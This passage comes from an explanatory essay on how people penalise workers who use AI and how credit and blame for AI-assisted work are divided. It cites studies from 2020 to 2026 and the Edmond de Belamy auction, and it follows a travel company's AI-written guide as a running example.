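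The researchers collected these answers in 2023, when chatbots were new. Later experiments suggest that the penalty persists, at least in some settings. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers rated other workers' profiles and earned money for predicting their later performance. The raters gave lower marks to people who had relied more on AI, even though the profiles also showed how accurate each person had been. This may be partly reasonable, because accuracy with AI's help is weaker evidence of a worker's own ability. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of others who had used a language model.

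Visible effort may soften the penalty. In *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 70 university students, 73% said they would pay more for work made by a human, but evidence of the process, such as a video, also improved their view of AI-made work. The sample was small, and people who say they would pay more may not do so.

*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes AI users as "losing on both sides", because they take full responsibility but share the credit. At the travel company, the marketing employee is likely to be the one who loses. The company gets a usable guide either way, but the employee looks less impressive if the guide is good and careless if it is wrong. The employee therefore has a reason to hide the agent's part, which makes an honest credit line less likely.

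### A tool's work or an agent's work

How people describe the AI also affects who gets the credit. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine learning system, for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. Publicity for the sale presented the AI as the creator. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected, printed and marketed the picture. Robbie Barrat, a young artist whose published code Obvious had apparently adapted, got nothing.

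In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described a similar artwork to each participant, saying either that an artist had used the AI as a tool or that the AI was itself the artist. Participants who were told the AI was the artist held it more responsible, and they gave less money to the human artist and more to the technologist who had built the system. The pattern was the same when participants divided a fine for copyright infringement instead of a reward. Under both accounts, participants judged the human artist to be the most responsible person.

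Vignettes about art may not predict how people judge ordinary business. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much participants saw the AI systems they used every day as human-like and how much they blamed the AI. But if the effect does carry over, a travel company that announces "our AI agent wrote this guide" would shift some of the credit to its vendor, and the same wording would shift some of the blame there after the archive disappeared.
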